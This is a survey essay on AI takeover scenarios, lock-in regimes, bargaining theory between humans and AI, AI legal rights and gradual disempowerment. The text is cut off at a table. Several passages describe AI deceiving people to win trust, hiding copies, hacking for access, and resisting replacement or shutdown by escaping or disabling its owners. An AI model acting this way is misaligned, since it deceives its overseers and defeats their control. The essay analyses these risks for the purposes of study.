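Dictatorships have ended when rulers died and their heirs quarreled, lieutenants changed sides, crowds protested, foreign armies invaded, or later generations stopped believing in the founding ideas. Bostrom thinks surveillance and mind control could make a singleton permanently stable. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives a more detailed version of this argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human mental work.

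Finnveden and colleagues begin with the fact that computers can copy information exactly and correct errors in the copies. Each generation reads a founder's written laws differently, but an AI that held the founder's values could apply those values to new cases itself. The regime could compare the AI with stored copies and restore the original if it had drifted. Such an AI would not age, so there would be no succession crisis. Other AI systems with the same values could serve as police and officials, leaving no human lieutenants to rebel. Copies in many places would protect the regime against natural disasters. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution of this kind could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

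Their conclusion depends on two demanding conditions: developers must know how to reliably give AI systems chosen values, and the institution must start with enough power to defend itself against all outsiders. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. A dictator who controlled one country would first have to complete the four steps listed above.

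Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest points of his series of essays on the importance of this century. In *Weak point in “most important century”* he admits that his treatment was "pretty hand-wavy" and rested partly on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-In* is more thorough, but it too is an argument about what technology could make possible, and no institution has lasted long enough to test it.

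One reply is that regimes split from within. Bostrom's point that conspirators have to fear one another also applies to people who already hold power. If ten people share command of an AI army, someone has to decide whom it obeys when they disagree, and each has reason to take control of that decision first. Such a quarrel would be more likely to change the rulers than to free their subjects, but it could give outsiders an opening. A single ruler would have no partners to fear, but he would still die eventually, unless medicine could prevent it. The succession would then be as uncertain as ever, unless he had handed power to an AI that would outlive him, and he might be unwilling to create an AI that would resist him if he changed his mind.

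Another reply is that the risk from surprises accumulates, so even a small yearly chance of collapse makes collapse almost certain over a long enough period. If the chance is *p* each year, the probability that the regime survives for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gives the following results.

| Chance of collapse each year | Time until the odds of survival fall to one half |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 69 years |
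| 1 in 1,000 | about 690 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 690,000 years |

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need a yearly risk of collapse below one in a million, which no government has come near. This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, which supporters of the lock-in argument have good reason to reject. A regime that survived its first century could use that time to find and fix its weaknesses, and its risk would then keep falling. But new technology could also hinder such a regime. Bostrom suggests that wider use of encryption might make it harder to form a singleton that relies on strong central control.

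It is therefore very uncertain whether such a regime could last forever. A regime that no one could remove for several centuries would hardly differ from a permanent one for the people living under it, and it is more plausible because AI would only have to do somewhat better what secret police and loyal armies already do.

### When domination would be a catastrophe

A small group that ruled the world would not necessarily ruin it. In the second ending of *AI 2027*, the committee uses its power in a way that is mostly good for humanity. With the wealth that superintelligence could produce, rulers could give everyone a comfortable life at little cost to themselves. Bostrom mentions that a singleton run by a superintelligent machine might confine itself to a few basic tasks, such as keeping the peace, and be almost undetectable in daily life. It might also preserve a variety of societies, so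 that people could learn from one another's successes and mistakes.

People who seize power by deceit are probably less kind and less scrupulous than most. Many past rulers treated their subjects tolerably because they needed healthy workers and willing soldiers. A ruler served by machines would need neither, so the subjects' welfare would depend on the ruler's goodwill alone. Bostrom's list of outcomes to avoid includes one in which a state, an elite or an individual uses a decisive advantage to harm everyone else or to take enormous resources. He suggests that a singleton set up by agreement beforehand could have shared the benefits more equally.

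People also disagree about what would be lost under a kind ruler. Ball holds that no amount of scientific progress or economic growth would justify the long-term loss of individual autonomy, so he would consider such a regime a disaster however well it treated people. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live might accept it, but would still have a reason to object if nobody could change the arrangement, because well-meaning rulers can be badly wrong. A government that had permanently fixed its values in 1750 would very likely have made slavery permanent, and most of its founders would have seen nothing wrong with that.

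## The case that power would stay divided

A ruler could fix the world's values permanently only if nobody else kept enough power to resist. People who hold the third position expect others to keep that much power. They doubt that any one agent will become strong enough to beat the rest, and they think that even an agent strong enough to conquer would usually do better by trading.

Matthew Barnett has argued for both claims. He works at Mechanize, a start-up that makes training environments for AI systems, and he generally favours developing AI quickly. Barnett grants that an AI may have goals very different from ours and may lie about them while it is weak, but he doubts that it will later attack and take over the world. He expects AI systems to compromise, trade and work within the law, much as people do now. Because their laws would develop from ours, he thinks humans would probably keep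 property and rights, and could be rich in absolute terms even if AI systems came to hold most of the power.

### How unequal power usually is

Barnett argues from how power is distributed today. Wealth among individuals, revenue among companies and strength among nations all roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few members have far more than the rest. Yet a single member rarely has more than about 80 per cent of the total. Barnett concludes that, unless AI is special in some way, one AI or one united group of AIs is unlikely to be able to take over the world easily.

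The 80 per cent mark is higher than necessary, since just over half of the world's strength would be enough, or less against divided opponents. The result also depends on what one counts. The government of a stable country controls nearly all organised force within it, but no government has ever done so worldwide.

In an online discussion of Barnett's argument, one critic suggested comparing the power of biological species instead. Humans, not chimpanzees, decide what happens to chimpanzee habitats. This seems the better comparison if AI systems come to far exceed people. Companies and nations stay roughly similar in capability because similar people work for all of them, and those people can copy a rival's invention or take a job with the rival. Chimpanzees can't catch up with humans this way because they can't understand human technology.

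The species comparison doesn't show that one agent will dominate. Humanity is far more powerful than any other species, but billions of people and about two hundred governments share that power. AI systems could likewise hold nearly all the world's power and still be rivals. Barnett expects them to get better at coordinating only gradually, so he thinks people would notice if they were starting to merge into one agent.

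### Progress that everyone shares

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has long argued against Yudkowsky that AI is likely to follow the usual pattern. In his view, most progress comes from a huge number of small improvements by many people in many places. Teams copy one another's ideas and buy one another's tools, so even a team that makes an important discovery depends on outsiders for nearly everything else. He expects AI to develop this way too, through an economy of firms that improve together. One project could outgrow the world only if it could do by itself what all those other firms do, and do it faster.

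In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to change one's environment. A program could be brilliant at planning military campaigns but have no soldiers to carry them out. Modern people have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but much more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI could add to human power in the same way. For a system to gain power of its own, somebody would normally have to give it access to money, machines or weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. They also expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because firms, laws and habits have to adapt.

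This is a good answer to anyone who infers power directly from intelligence, but it is less reassuring about an AI that takes access without permission, by hacking computers or deceiving people, as Bostrom and Karnofsky imagine. An owner would also learn little from a record of good work on minor tasks if the AI was behaving well to win trust. Competition may also make organisations less patient than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, since a firm that waits ten years to automate could lose its customers to one that doesn't.

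### Defenders with advanced AI

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts much faster progress for the sake of argument. His 2025 reply to *AI 2027* focuses on the ending in which AI wipes out humanity. Kokotajlo (2025) reproduces Buterin's essay and answers it passage by passage in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

Buterin objects that the attacker in *AI 2027* gains enormous abilities while everyone else's stay roughly where they were. In that scenario, medicine will be able to cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, so he argues that people should also have far better protection against an engineered disease. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit ordinary buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps. He also imagines wearable devices that make and inject treatments on demand.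 People could resist manipulation with the help of AI systems that run on their own machines and are loyal to them. He generally prefers making potential victims hard to harm to having one all-powerful authority hunt for attackers, because a hostile AI could take over that authority.

Whether power stays divided depends heavily on how far the second-strongest AI is behind the strongest. That gap widens when progress accelerates, as in Bostrom's example of two competing projects. Buterin told the 80,000 Hours podcast that ordinary exponential growth would leave the ratios of power among AIs unchanged. In the worst case, one developer makes a sudden leap, such as discovering nanotechnology, and uses it to find all the other improvements first. If two projects follow the same path six months apart, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower while capability doubles every year,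 and 64 times as capable once the doubling time shrinks to one month.

Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly rival AI could foil any particular method of attack if it had time to prepare. But he expects the leading companies to merge with their rivals or drive them out of business, leaving no such AI. He also thinks a six-month lead would probably be too long. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of one another and at least one had an AI that was truly on humanity's side, but he fears that the extra work of making such an AI would set a company back by more than three months. Surviving the first strike would also not be enough, because even if no AI could hack France's power grid, France would still face a robot army built by the world's two largest economies.

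Tom Davidson, who worked on Forethought's study of coups, was more optimistic in the comments. He argued that a takeover would need a lot of physical equipment, and if that took years to build, defenders six months behind might still be in time. He saw this as a reason not to combine all advanced AI work in a single project. The researcher Abram Demski pointed out that the defensive technology would come from AI too. If the best AI systems were all allied against humans, they could fail to produce that technology or produce a poor version. Even hundreds of AI companies might not solve this, because they would train their systems with similar methods and data. Yudkowsky doubted that people would build defences in time at all, noting that Covid-19 had not led to massive investment in fast protection against the next disease.

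Buterin explains convincingly how a divided world could defend itself, but gives much less reason to think the world would be divided when an attack came.

### Why conquest might not pay

Barnett's other objection applies even to an agent that could win. An AI that wants more of something can fight everyone for it, or get rich legally and buy it. Fighting uses up resources, and the AI could lose everything it has if it is defeated. Barnett adds that if AI systems could easily defeat all of humanity, then humans are no real threat to them, and they have little to gain from defeating us.

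Political scientists have a more exact version of this argument, known as the bargaining theory of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why wars happen when both sides would be better off reaching the same settlement without fighting. Suppose two states are dividing $100. War would cost each state $20 and give each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than $30, such as $50 each or $65 and $35.

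More generally, let *p* be one side's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the losses that war would cause to that side and to its opponent, as shares of the prize. Both prefer peace to war if the first side's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. Such a range always exists because war always causes some loss. Fearon assumes that both sides can divide the prize finely and that neither enjoys gambling for its own sake. A machine that maximised its expected gains would meet the second condition, since it would be indifferent to risk.

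The theory predicts peace even between unequal parties, but the terms may be very unequal. If an AI had a 95 per cent chance of beating humanity, and each side would lose the equivalent of 5 per cent of the prize by fighting, the AI would accept no less than 90 per cent. Humans would keep at most a tenth, and perhaps almost nothing. Both sides would do better than in a war, but people would be much worse off than they are now.

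One of Fearon's explanations for why wars still happen is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has reason to mislead the other about them. If both states in the example were certain of victory, each would demand at least $80 of the $100, and no split could satisfy both. They could try to settle the disagreement by revealing their capabilities, but a state that explains how it plans to win may lose the means to do so. An AI would face a severe version of this problem. It might be able to prove its strength only by revealing the security holes it had found or the hidden copies it had made, and people would then close the holes and delete the copies.

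### The commitment problem

Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem. Even when both sides know each other's strength perfectly, a bargain can fail because a party that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to keep its side. No court can force states to keep their promises, and there might be none that could force a powerful AI to keep its own.

In an invented example, humans and an AI are dividing everything of value, which totals 1. The AI's chance of winning a war is 0.3 today and will be 0.9 once it has built more data centres and robots. In a war, each side would lose 0.1 of whatever remains to be divided. A tenth of the total value comes before the AI's chance of winning rises, and nine tenths comes after.

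If humans fight today, they have a 0.7 chance of winning and pay 0.1, so war is worth 0.6 to them. If they keep the peace, the AI can let them have everything until the shift. After that, it could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of what remains by fighting, so it will not settle for less, and humans cannot get more than 0.2. The most that peace can be worth to them is therefore:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

This is less than half of what humans can expect from war, so they attack. The AI then expects only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Both sides would have preferred a permanent split of 0.7 for humans and 0.3 for the AI. The AI might sincerely promise such a split, but nobody could hold it to the promise after the shift.

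Fearon's own model is harsher, because it lets the rising side make the demands. War is then the rational choice for the declining side when

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising side's chances of winning before and after the shift, δ is the weight of each period relative to the one before it, and *c* is the declining side's cost of war. The unit for *c* is the value of holding the whole prize for one period. In the example, δ is 0.9 and *c* is 1, so the left side is 0.51 and the right side is only 0.01. After the shift the AI would leave humans nothing, and peace would be worth 0.1 to them.

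If the AI is as generous as it can afford to be, one sufficiently large change in the numbers makes peace possible again.

| What changes | Humans can do as well from peace as from war if |
|---|---|
| The AI's later chance of winning | it is no higher than about 0.54 |
| The cost of war to each side | it is at least about 0.27 |
| The share of total value before the shift | it is at least one half |

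Small shifts in power are therefore much less dangerous than large ones, and a very destructive war is easier to avoid than a less destructive one. Fearon stresses that the declining side goes to war because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. People who were sure that an AI would never use violence might still try to destroy it before it could dictate terms.

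Fearon says the rising side could avoid this problem by limiting its new strength or handing some of it over. An AI that wanted to reassure people could, for instance, accept a cap on its computing hardware, but people would have to be able to check that it kept to the cap. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, thinks such checks would be impossible with a superintelligence, because any checking tools it gave us could contain flaws that we would never find.

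### A temporary edge

The AI can also be the side whose power is declining. One of Barnett's critics argued that powerful AI would help people quickly get better at controlling AI, so a misaligned system with an advantage over humans might expect to lose it soon. It would have to use that advantage quickly, and preferably by surprise, which would make long negotiations difficult. Even if people never learned to control AI, today's systems might dislike the goals of the next generation and want to act before it replaced them. This is the same commitment problem with the roles reversed, since people cannot credibly promise an AI that they won't replace it when they have something better.

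Barnett replied that this argument wrongly assumes one bloc of misaligned AIs facing one bloc of humans and loyal AIs. He expects many people, companies and AI systems to compete, with no clear division between the loyal and the disloyal. An AI that tried to seize power in such a world would have to contend with rivals of every kind. But he agreed that a rapid change in the balance of power was a real problem, and a better reason to expect violence than the others he had heard. The critic said that if AI systems acquired more than 95 per cent of the world's capital within a few years and had no vote, governments might well tax it away or confiscate it. Barnett hopes for institutions flexible enough to give rising powers an acceptable deal before they feel driven to a coup.

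Other critics thought he had overestimated how much an AI would lose in a war. If it stood to gain the energy of whole stars, a conflict on Earth that set it back by 50 years would be a trivial loss. In Fearon's model, when war would do very little damage, the range of acceptable bargains narrows but doesn't disappear, and a small mistake about the other side's strength could then be enough to start a war. Weak humans may also still be a threat, because as long as people can build new AI systems, they can build one with goals that conflict with those of the present ones.

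Another critic pointed out that Spain conquered the New World while quarrelling with England. Rival AI systems could likewise dispossess humanity without uniting. Barnett answered that colonisers and colonised peoples had separate legal systems and little common history, whereas AI systems would inherit human institutions. His answer holds only while AI systems gain from keeping those institutions. People with military power have often changed rules that no longer suited them.

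Barnett put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10 per cent, because revolutions do happen, and thought it might be considerably higher in the very long run. Some critics objected to the time limit, arguing that if AI systems think and act much faster than people, 50 years could bring as much upheaval as thousands of years of earlier history. Barnett replied that, as far as he remembered, wars had not become more frequent as economies grew. This is weak evidence about AI, because past economic growth did not make people think faster.

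### Legal rights for AI systems

Barnett proposes giving AI systems legal rights to reduce the danger of a revolt. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, develop this proposal in detail in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). Barnett recommended an earlier version of their article in a 2024 post with the same title, saying it matched many of his own thoughts.

Salib and Goldstein focus on AI of moderate power, which might escape or defeat human control but might also lose. People can switch off much weaker systems, and a system that could reliably overpower humanity might not need anything from us. They expect a wide range of roughly human-level AI between these extremes.

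Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. Suppose a company has a system whose goals overlap with its own by 40 per cent, and could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The company will want to switch, and will have the legal right to. A system that can reason strategically will foresee this, and may try to escape or disable anyone who could shut it down. Its owners then have even more reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

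Salib and Goldstein reject two simpler remedies. Punishment would not deter an AI that already expected its owner to delete it. A right not to be shut down would help the AI only by making humans worse off, and people could not credibly promise to respect that right as AI became more capable. They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as companies already can. They don't think political rights are necessary.

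Courts could enforce ordinary bargains between people and AIs, such as giving an AI computing time in return for a cure for a cancer, but they couldn't enforce a contract for peace between humanity and AI, because a breach might leave nobody to bring a case. Each ordinary bargain would leave both sides a little better off. Salib and Goldstein argue that billions of these bargains would eventually be worth more than anything either side could gain by destroying the other. The invented payoffs below show how trade changes the game.

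| What the two sides do | Payoffs without trade | Payoffs with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 3 each | 7 each |
| One attacks and the other does not | 5 for the attacker, 0 for the victim | 5 for the attacker, 0 for the victim |
| Both attack | 1 each | 1 each |

Without trade, attacking is always the better choice. With trade, a side does better by keeping the peace if it expects peace (7 rather than 5), but by attacking if it expects an attack (1 rather than 0). Legal rights could make peace stable without guaranteeing it, and each side would still need some reason to trust the other.

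The gains from trade also have to be large enough. Fearon describes two gunslingers who each most want to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of many future meetings doesn't make them cooperate, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. Trade can change this only if each gunslinger would gain more from trading with the other than from killing him.

Salib and Goldstein argue that people might remain useful to AI systems that could do every job better, because of what economists call comparative advantage. If an AI can earn $1,000 an hour designing medicines, it gives up that income for every hour it spends checking deliveries. It would do better to pay a person $20 an hour to check them, even if the person is slower.

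Comparative advantage does not ensure that human wages would be enough to live on, or that trade is worth more to the AI than the land and energy it could take by force. Conquest is usually a poor investment today partly because a country's workers are its most valuable resource, and war kills them or drives them away. An AI that could replace those workers would lose much less by fighting.

Property rights might also make AI systems more dangerous by letting them spend their earnings on hardware and influence. Salib and Goldstein think this is less likely than it seems. An AI that owns property has something to lose, so courts could deter it from fraud or violence with fines and other penalties, as they do with companies. These penalties would deter it only while someone was strong enough to enforce them.

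## The case that divided power is the greater danger

Fines and lawsuits can restrain AI systems only while people control the courts and governments that enforce them. People who hold the fourth position think humanity could lose that control, or die out, without any single agent taking control. Firms and states would hand more and more work to AI because their competitors were doing the same, and nobody would have the power to make them all stop.

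### How institutions could stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think a bigger reason is that these institutions can't run without people. This is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a state that runs without them.

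In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to labour. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and that money comes mostly from work. If AI did the work more cheaply, wages would shrink, and firms would have less reason to serve people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people could move into others, but AI might compete in nearly every kind of mental work at once. In the figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite, labour's share of output has stayed stable for over a century, so they show no sign that this process had begun.

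Their argument about states resembles Ball's, but they add a comparison with "rentier states", which rely on income from oil or similar sources. Such a government needs little from its taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so it can ignore everyone else. The comparison has limits, since Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. A country's earlier institutions therefore seem to matter a great deal.

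Ideas have also depended on people to spread them. A community that adopted a very destructive ideology tended to fail, which limited the harm the ideology could do. AI systems could pass ideas on without human help. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot began presenting itself as "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character. Users published their conversations with it, the texts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' systems. The harm was small, but this happened without any group of people setting out to preserve the character.

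Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first can easily turn into the second. Suppose the economy grows fiftyfold while people's share of income falls from 100 per cent to 5 per cent, leaving them two and a half times as rich as before. If AI-run firms bid up the price of land fiftyfold, people can afford only a twentieth as much land as before. Owning shares might not protect them for long either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

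All of this could happen even if no AI wanted power and every system did exactly what its user asked, so teaching AI systems to obey would not be enough to prevent it. This is the main difference from the takeovers that Bostrom and Karnofsky describe.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. That is a large assumption, because millions of unemployed voters might elect governments that stopped the process, or their anger might lead to wars and revolts that interrupted it. These voters would be acting while the economy and the army still needed them.

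### Automated firms and influence-seeking systems

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells more specific stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the main one, software companies sell assistants that can do a manager's job. Businesses that automate their decisions move faster, so the others follow. Automated companies in construction, utilities and manufacturing then trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. People get plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies are harming anyone. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing the wrong goals, their plants are well defended and people depend on them. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

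Critch then varies the details, so that engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks keep up by automating themselves, but the ending is the same. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person hurries to rejoin them. Similarly, restraining a single company would achieve little, because another would take its place.

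It is less clear why the companies would ruin their own shareholders. An automated firm that faithfully served its owners could trade just as fast as any other, and its owners would not want it to make the air unbreathable. Critch's companies behave differently because trial and error has shaped their goals, which nobody fully understands. His story therefore depends on misaligned AI as well as competition. Competition alone could still seriously damage anything the firms share, such as the air, because each firm's owners would gain all the profit from polluting it and bear only a small part of the harm.

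Critch's stories about war depend less on strange goals. To deter each other, two countries each build a system that detects attacks and retaliates with full force. Nobody is trying to dominate the world, but one false alarm kills everyone, whether a machine or a misinformed officer gives the order.

Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. This is a personal judgement, and most of the steps in his stories have no record from which to calculate a probability.

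In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano describes two ways of losing control. In the first, AI becomes very good at achieving whatever people can measure, and society drifts away from what they actually want. For example, a police force judged by the number of reported crimes can improve its results by making crimes harder to report. In the second, training accidentally produces systems that seek influence, and these spread because they are good at gaining it. Eventually these systems come into conflict with people, and military leaders may give orders and find that nothing happens.

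The second story is close to Karnofsky's uprising. In the discussion that followed, Carl Shulman complained that readers had concluded there would be no robot armies. Christiano agreed that such armies were an important part of the second story. He expected a robot takeover soon after the first story too, perhaps within about a year, but had emphasised the earlier period because he thought it was people's last chance to act. He also expected failure to come before AI systems could defeat a united humanity, since they would have easier ways to win than open war.

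Shulman doubted that people would keep only partial control for long. He argued that people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to build better AI and undo the damage, while people who could no longer undo it would soon lose nearly everything. If he is right, a slow loss of control is mainly an early stage of a takeover. Christiano himself had a median expectation that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

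### Whether people could still withdraw AI

People's chance of reversing the process depends heavily on when they try. A country that got a twentieth of its output from AI could shut the systems down and suffer a bad recession, but one that got four fifths of its output from AI would lose most of its income, and perhaps its food deliveries and hospitals too. In one version of Critch's story, governments cannot close the automated companies without fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Christiano similarly said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other workforce to turn to, and the AI workers could stop them from changing course.

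Before that stage, people have a great deal of power. They own the data centres, write the laws and command the armies, and they face no dominant opponent. But whoever holds back first is at a disadvantage. Critch imagines that countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and boom, after which stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of property and taxing AI revenue. They expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more it costs them. But they think intervention is still possible.

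People may also fail to notice that they need to act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small losses of human control until they had already given up their authority. Rising incomes would make the losses harder to see.

One advantage of division here is that humanity gets more than one chance to keep control of AI. Shulman could imagine AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan kept control of its own. That would be a disaster for most people, but a human government would survive.

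### A singleton as the cure

If competition prevents people from stopping, an authority above all the competitors could make them stop. Bostrom considers this the main attraction of a singleton. It could end arms races, which are expensive even when they don't lead to war. It could prevent a race to colonise space in which the competitors used up the resources they were racing for. It could also change which kinds of people, firms or machines prosper, if unrestrained competition favoured kinds that nobody would want to inherit the world.

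Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. He notes that human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nations, and that the League of Nations and the United Nations were each founded after a world war. This is weak evidence that nations will give way to a singleton, since neither body could compel a great power to do anything.

His chief objection to a singleton is that "all the eggs are in one basket". A singleton would have no rivals or neighbours to correct its failures. Running the whole world could also add layers of costly bureaucracy.

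As a rough comparison, suppose a singleton would end all wars but had a 10 per cent chance of turning out badly. If a divided world faced a one in a thousand chance of devastating war each year, its risk over a century would also be about 10 per cent. If the yearly chance were one in a hundred, the risk over a century would be about 63 per cent, and the singleton would look much safer. But survivors can rebuild after many wars, and they might never escape a bad singleton, so the two failures should not count equally.

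### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives a further reason for wanting strong authority. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons would have been a black ball if anybody could have made them from glass, metal and a battery.

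The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means that at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

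A black ball could give individuals the means of mass destruction, or give powerful states a strong reason to strike first. It could also tempt a great many people to do slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe, the kind of danger Kulveit and Critch describe. Bostrom thinks a gain of less than 1 per cent of a year's income might persuade half of humanity to do something that would make civilisation collapse if that many people did it.

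The general remedy Bostrom examines combines extremely effective policing with global governance. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the means, there are about 8,000 such people in the world, and police would have to stop nearly all of them. He imagines everyone wearing a collar with cameras and microphones while AI watches for suspicious behaviour. He estimates that this would cost $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He acknowledges that it could also help despots crush dissent, and does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

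Robin Hanson replied in a post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more harm with guns, germs, computers or anything else. He also worried that reasoning from unlikely extremes leads to bad policy, and cited the lawyers' saying that "bad cases make bad law".

Nuclear history supports each of them to some extent. Bostrom points out that after decades of fear, the great powers have achieved only limited disarmament. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945, all without a world government. Bostrom would attribute some of that to luck, since bombs happened to be hard to make.

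### Whether the cure creates the danger

An authority that could stop every state from building a forbidden AI would have to be strong enough to overrule the most powerful of them. It would then hold the power that people fear in a singleton. Bostrom recognises this, and says one superpower would be enough for his hypothesis if it were so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. The authority would need to settle only the most dangerous disputes, but its inspectors and weapons would work equally well for other purposes. Governments would also face the commitment problem, because an authority stronger than all of them could not bind itself to stay within its original limits.

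A singleton might not even stop gradual disempowerment. It would end the pressure from competitors, but it too could rely on AI and stop needing its subjects. Kulveit and colleagues describe a smaller version of this problem with welfare payments. If a state supports people whom AI has put out of work, they depend on the government instead of the market, and the government gets nothing from them in return.

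Slow dangers may call for a milder remedy. Bostrom observes that governments don't need to prevent every act of pollution, because dangerous emissions build up slowly and polluters can be punished afterwards. The same should hold for companies that hand too much control to AI, provided somebody can still punish them. A binding agreement among the few countries with the most advanced AI could relieve much of the pressure, though governments have barely begun to negotiate one. Such an agreement would not stop a lone fanatic with an engineered germ, so the case for it is strongest if the danger is slow.

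### Telling a slow loss of control from a seizure

Kulveit and colleagues propose detecting a slow loss of human influence by measuring AI's share of national output, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much these systems spend without supervision, and their role in courts and security forces. A rise in these figures would show that people were losing influence. To tell whether one agent was gaining it, one would also need to know who controlled the systems and what happened when somebody intervened.

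| Evidence | Slow loss of control | Seizure by one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI gains influence | Across many competing firms and states | Mainly in systems that share one controller or purpose |
| Effect of shutting down the leading system | Competitors take over its work and the trend continues | The trend stops or reverses |
| Concealment | Unnecessary, since firms advertise their automation | Hidden loyalties, secret copies or undeclared computing power |
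| Wages and taxes on work | Their share falls for years beforehand | Their share may hardly change beforehand |

The evidence could be mixed, because a plotter could wait for ordinary competition to automate the army and then take control of it. Seeing no signs of a plot would therefore be only mildly reassuring in a heavily automated country.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end human control, counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Governments could test part of this by running a ministry, a port or a power company without AI for a week. If the test failed, they would learn that people had become dependent on AI while there might still be time to train people to do the work. Success would be weaker evidence, since a country might manage without AI in one port but not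 everywhere at once.

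## Whether a leader could outgrow everyone else combined

Hanson objects that, to dominate, a single project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. The answers to this objection depend on whether AI progress would stay inside the project that made it and whether a leader could use other people's ideas while hiding its own.

### Whether progress would stay in one place

After reading *Superintelligence*, Hanson objected that "intelligence" covers skill at a great many mental tasks, and there is no single place to improve them all. He compared it to industry, which took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and then threatening the town with it.

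*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* looks back at the debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky began in 2008. It quotes Yudkowsky's forecast of a "fast, local increase in capability" that would take weeks or hours and leave one AI "way the hell smarter than anything else around".

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the first nuclear reactor to explain how quickly an AI might improve itself. A reactor's *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, and the reaction dies out if *k* is below one. The Chicago reactor of 1942 ran at a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. That was slow enough to control only because a few neutrons arrived late. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same *k* on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, *k* would stand for the further improvement that a system gets from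 reinvesting each improvement. Yudkowsky argues only that a small difference in the return on reinvestment can greatly change the result, not that AI will behave like uranium.

Even if *k* is high, one project might not get ahead, since a whole population of AI systems could improve one another just as quickly. Yudkowsky points out that human ancestors kept pulling ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements couldn't spread to chimpanzees. Knowledge, however, spreads between countries, which is why China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year when he wrote, compared with 3 per cent in richer Australia. He lists conditions that would make AI more like one case or the other.

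| Condition | One project pulls ahead | Many advance together |
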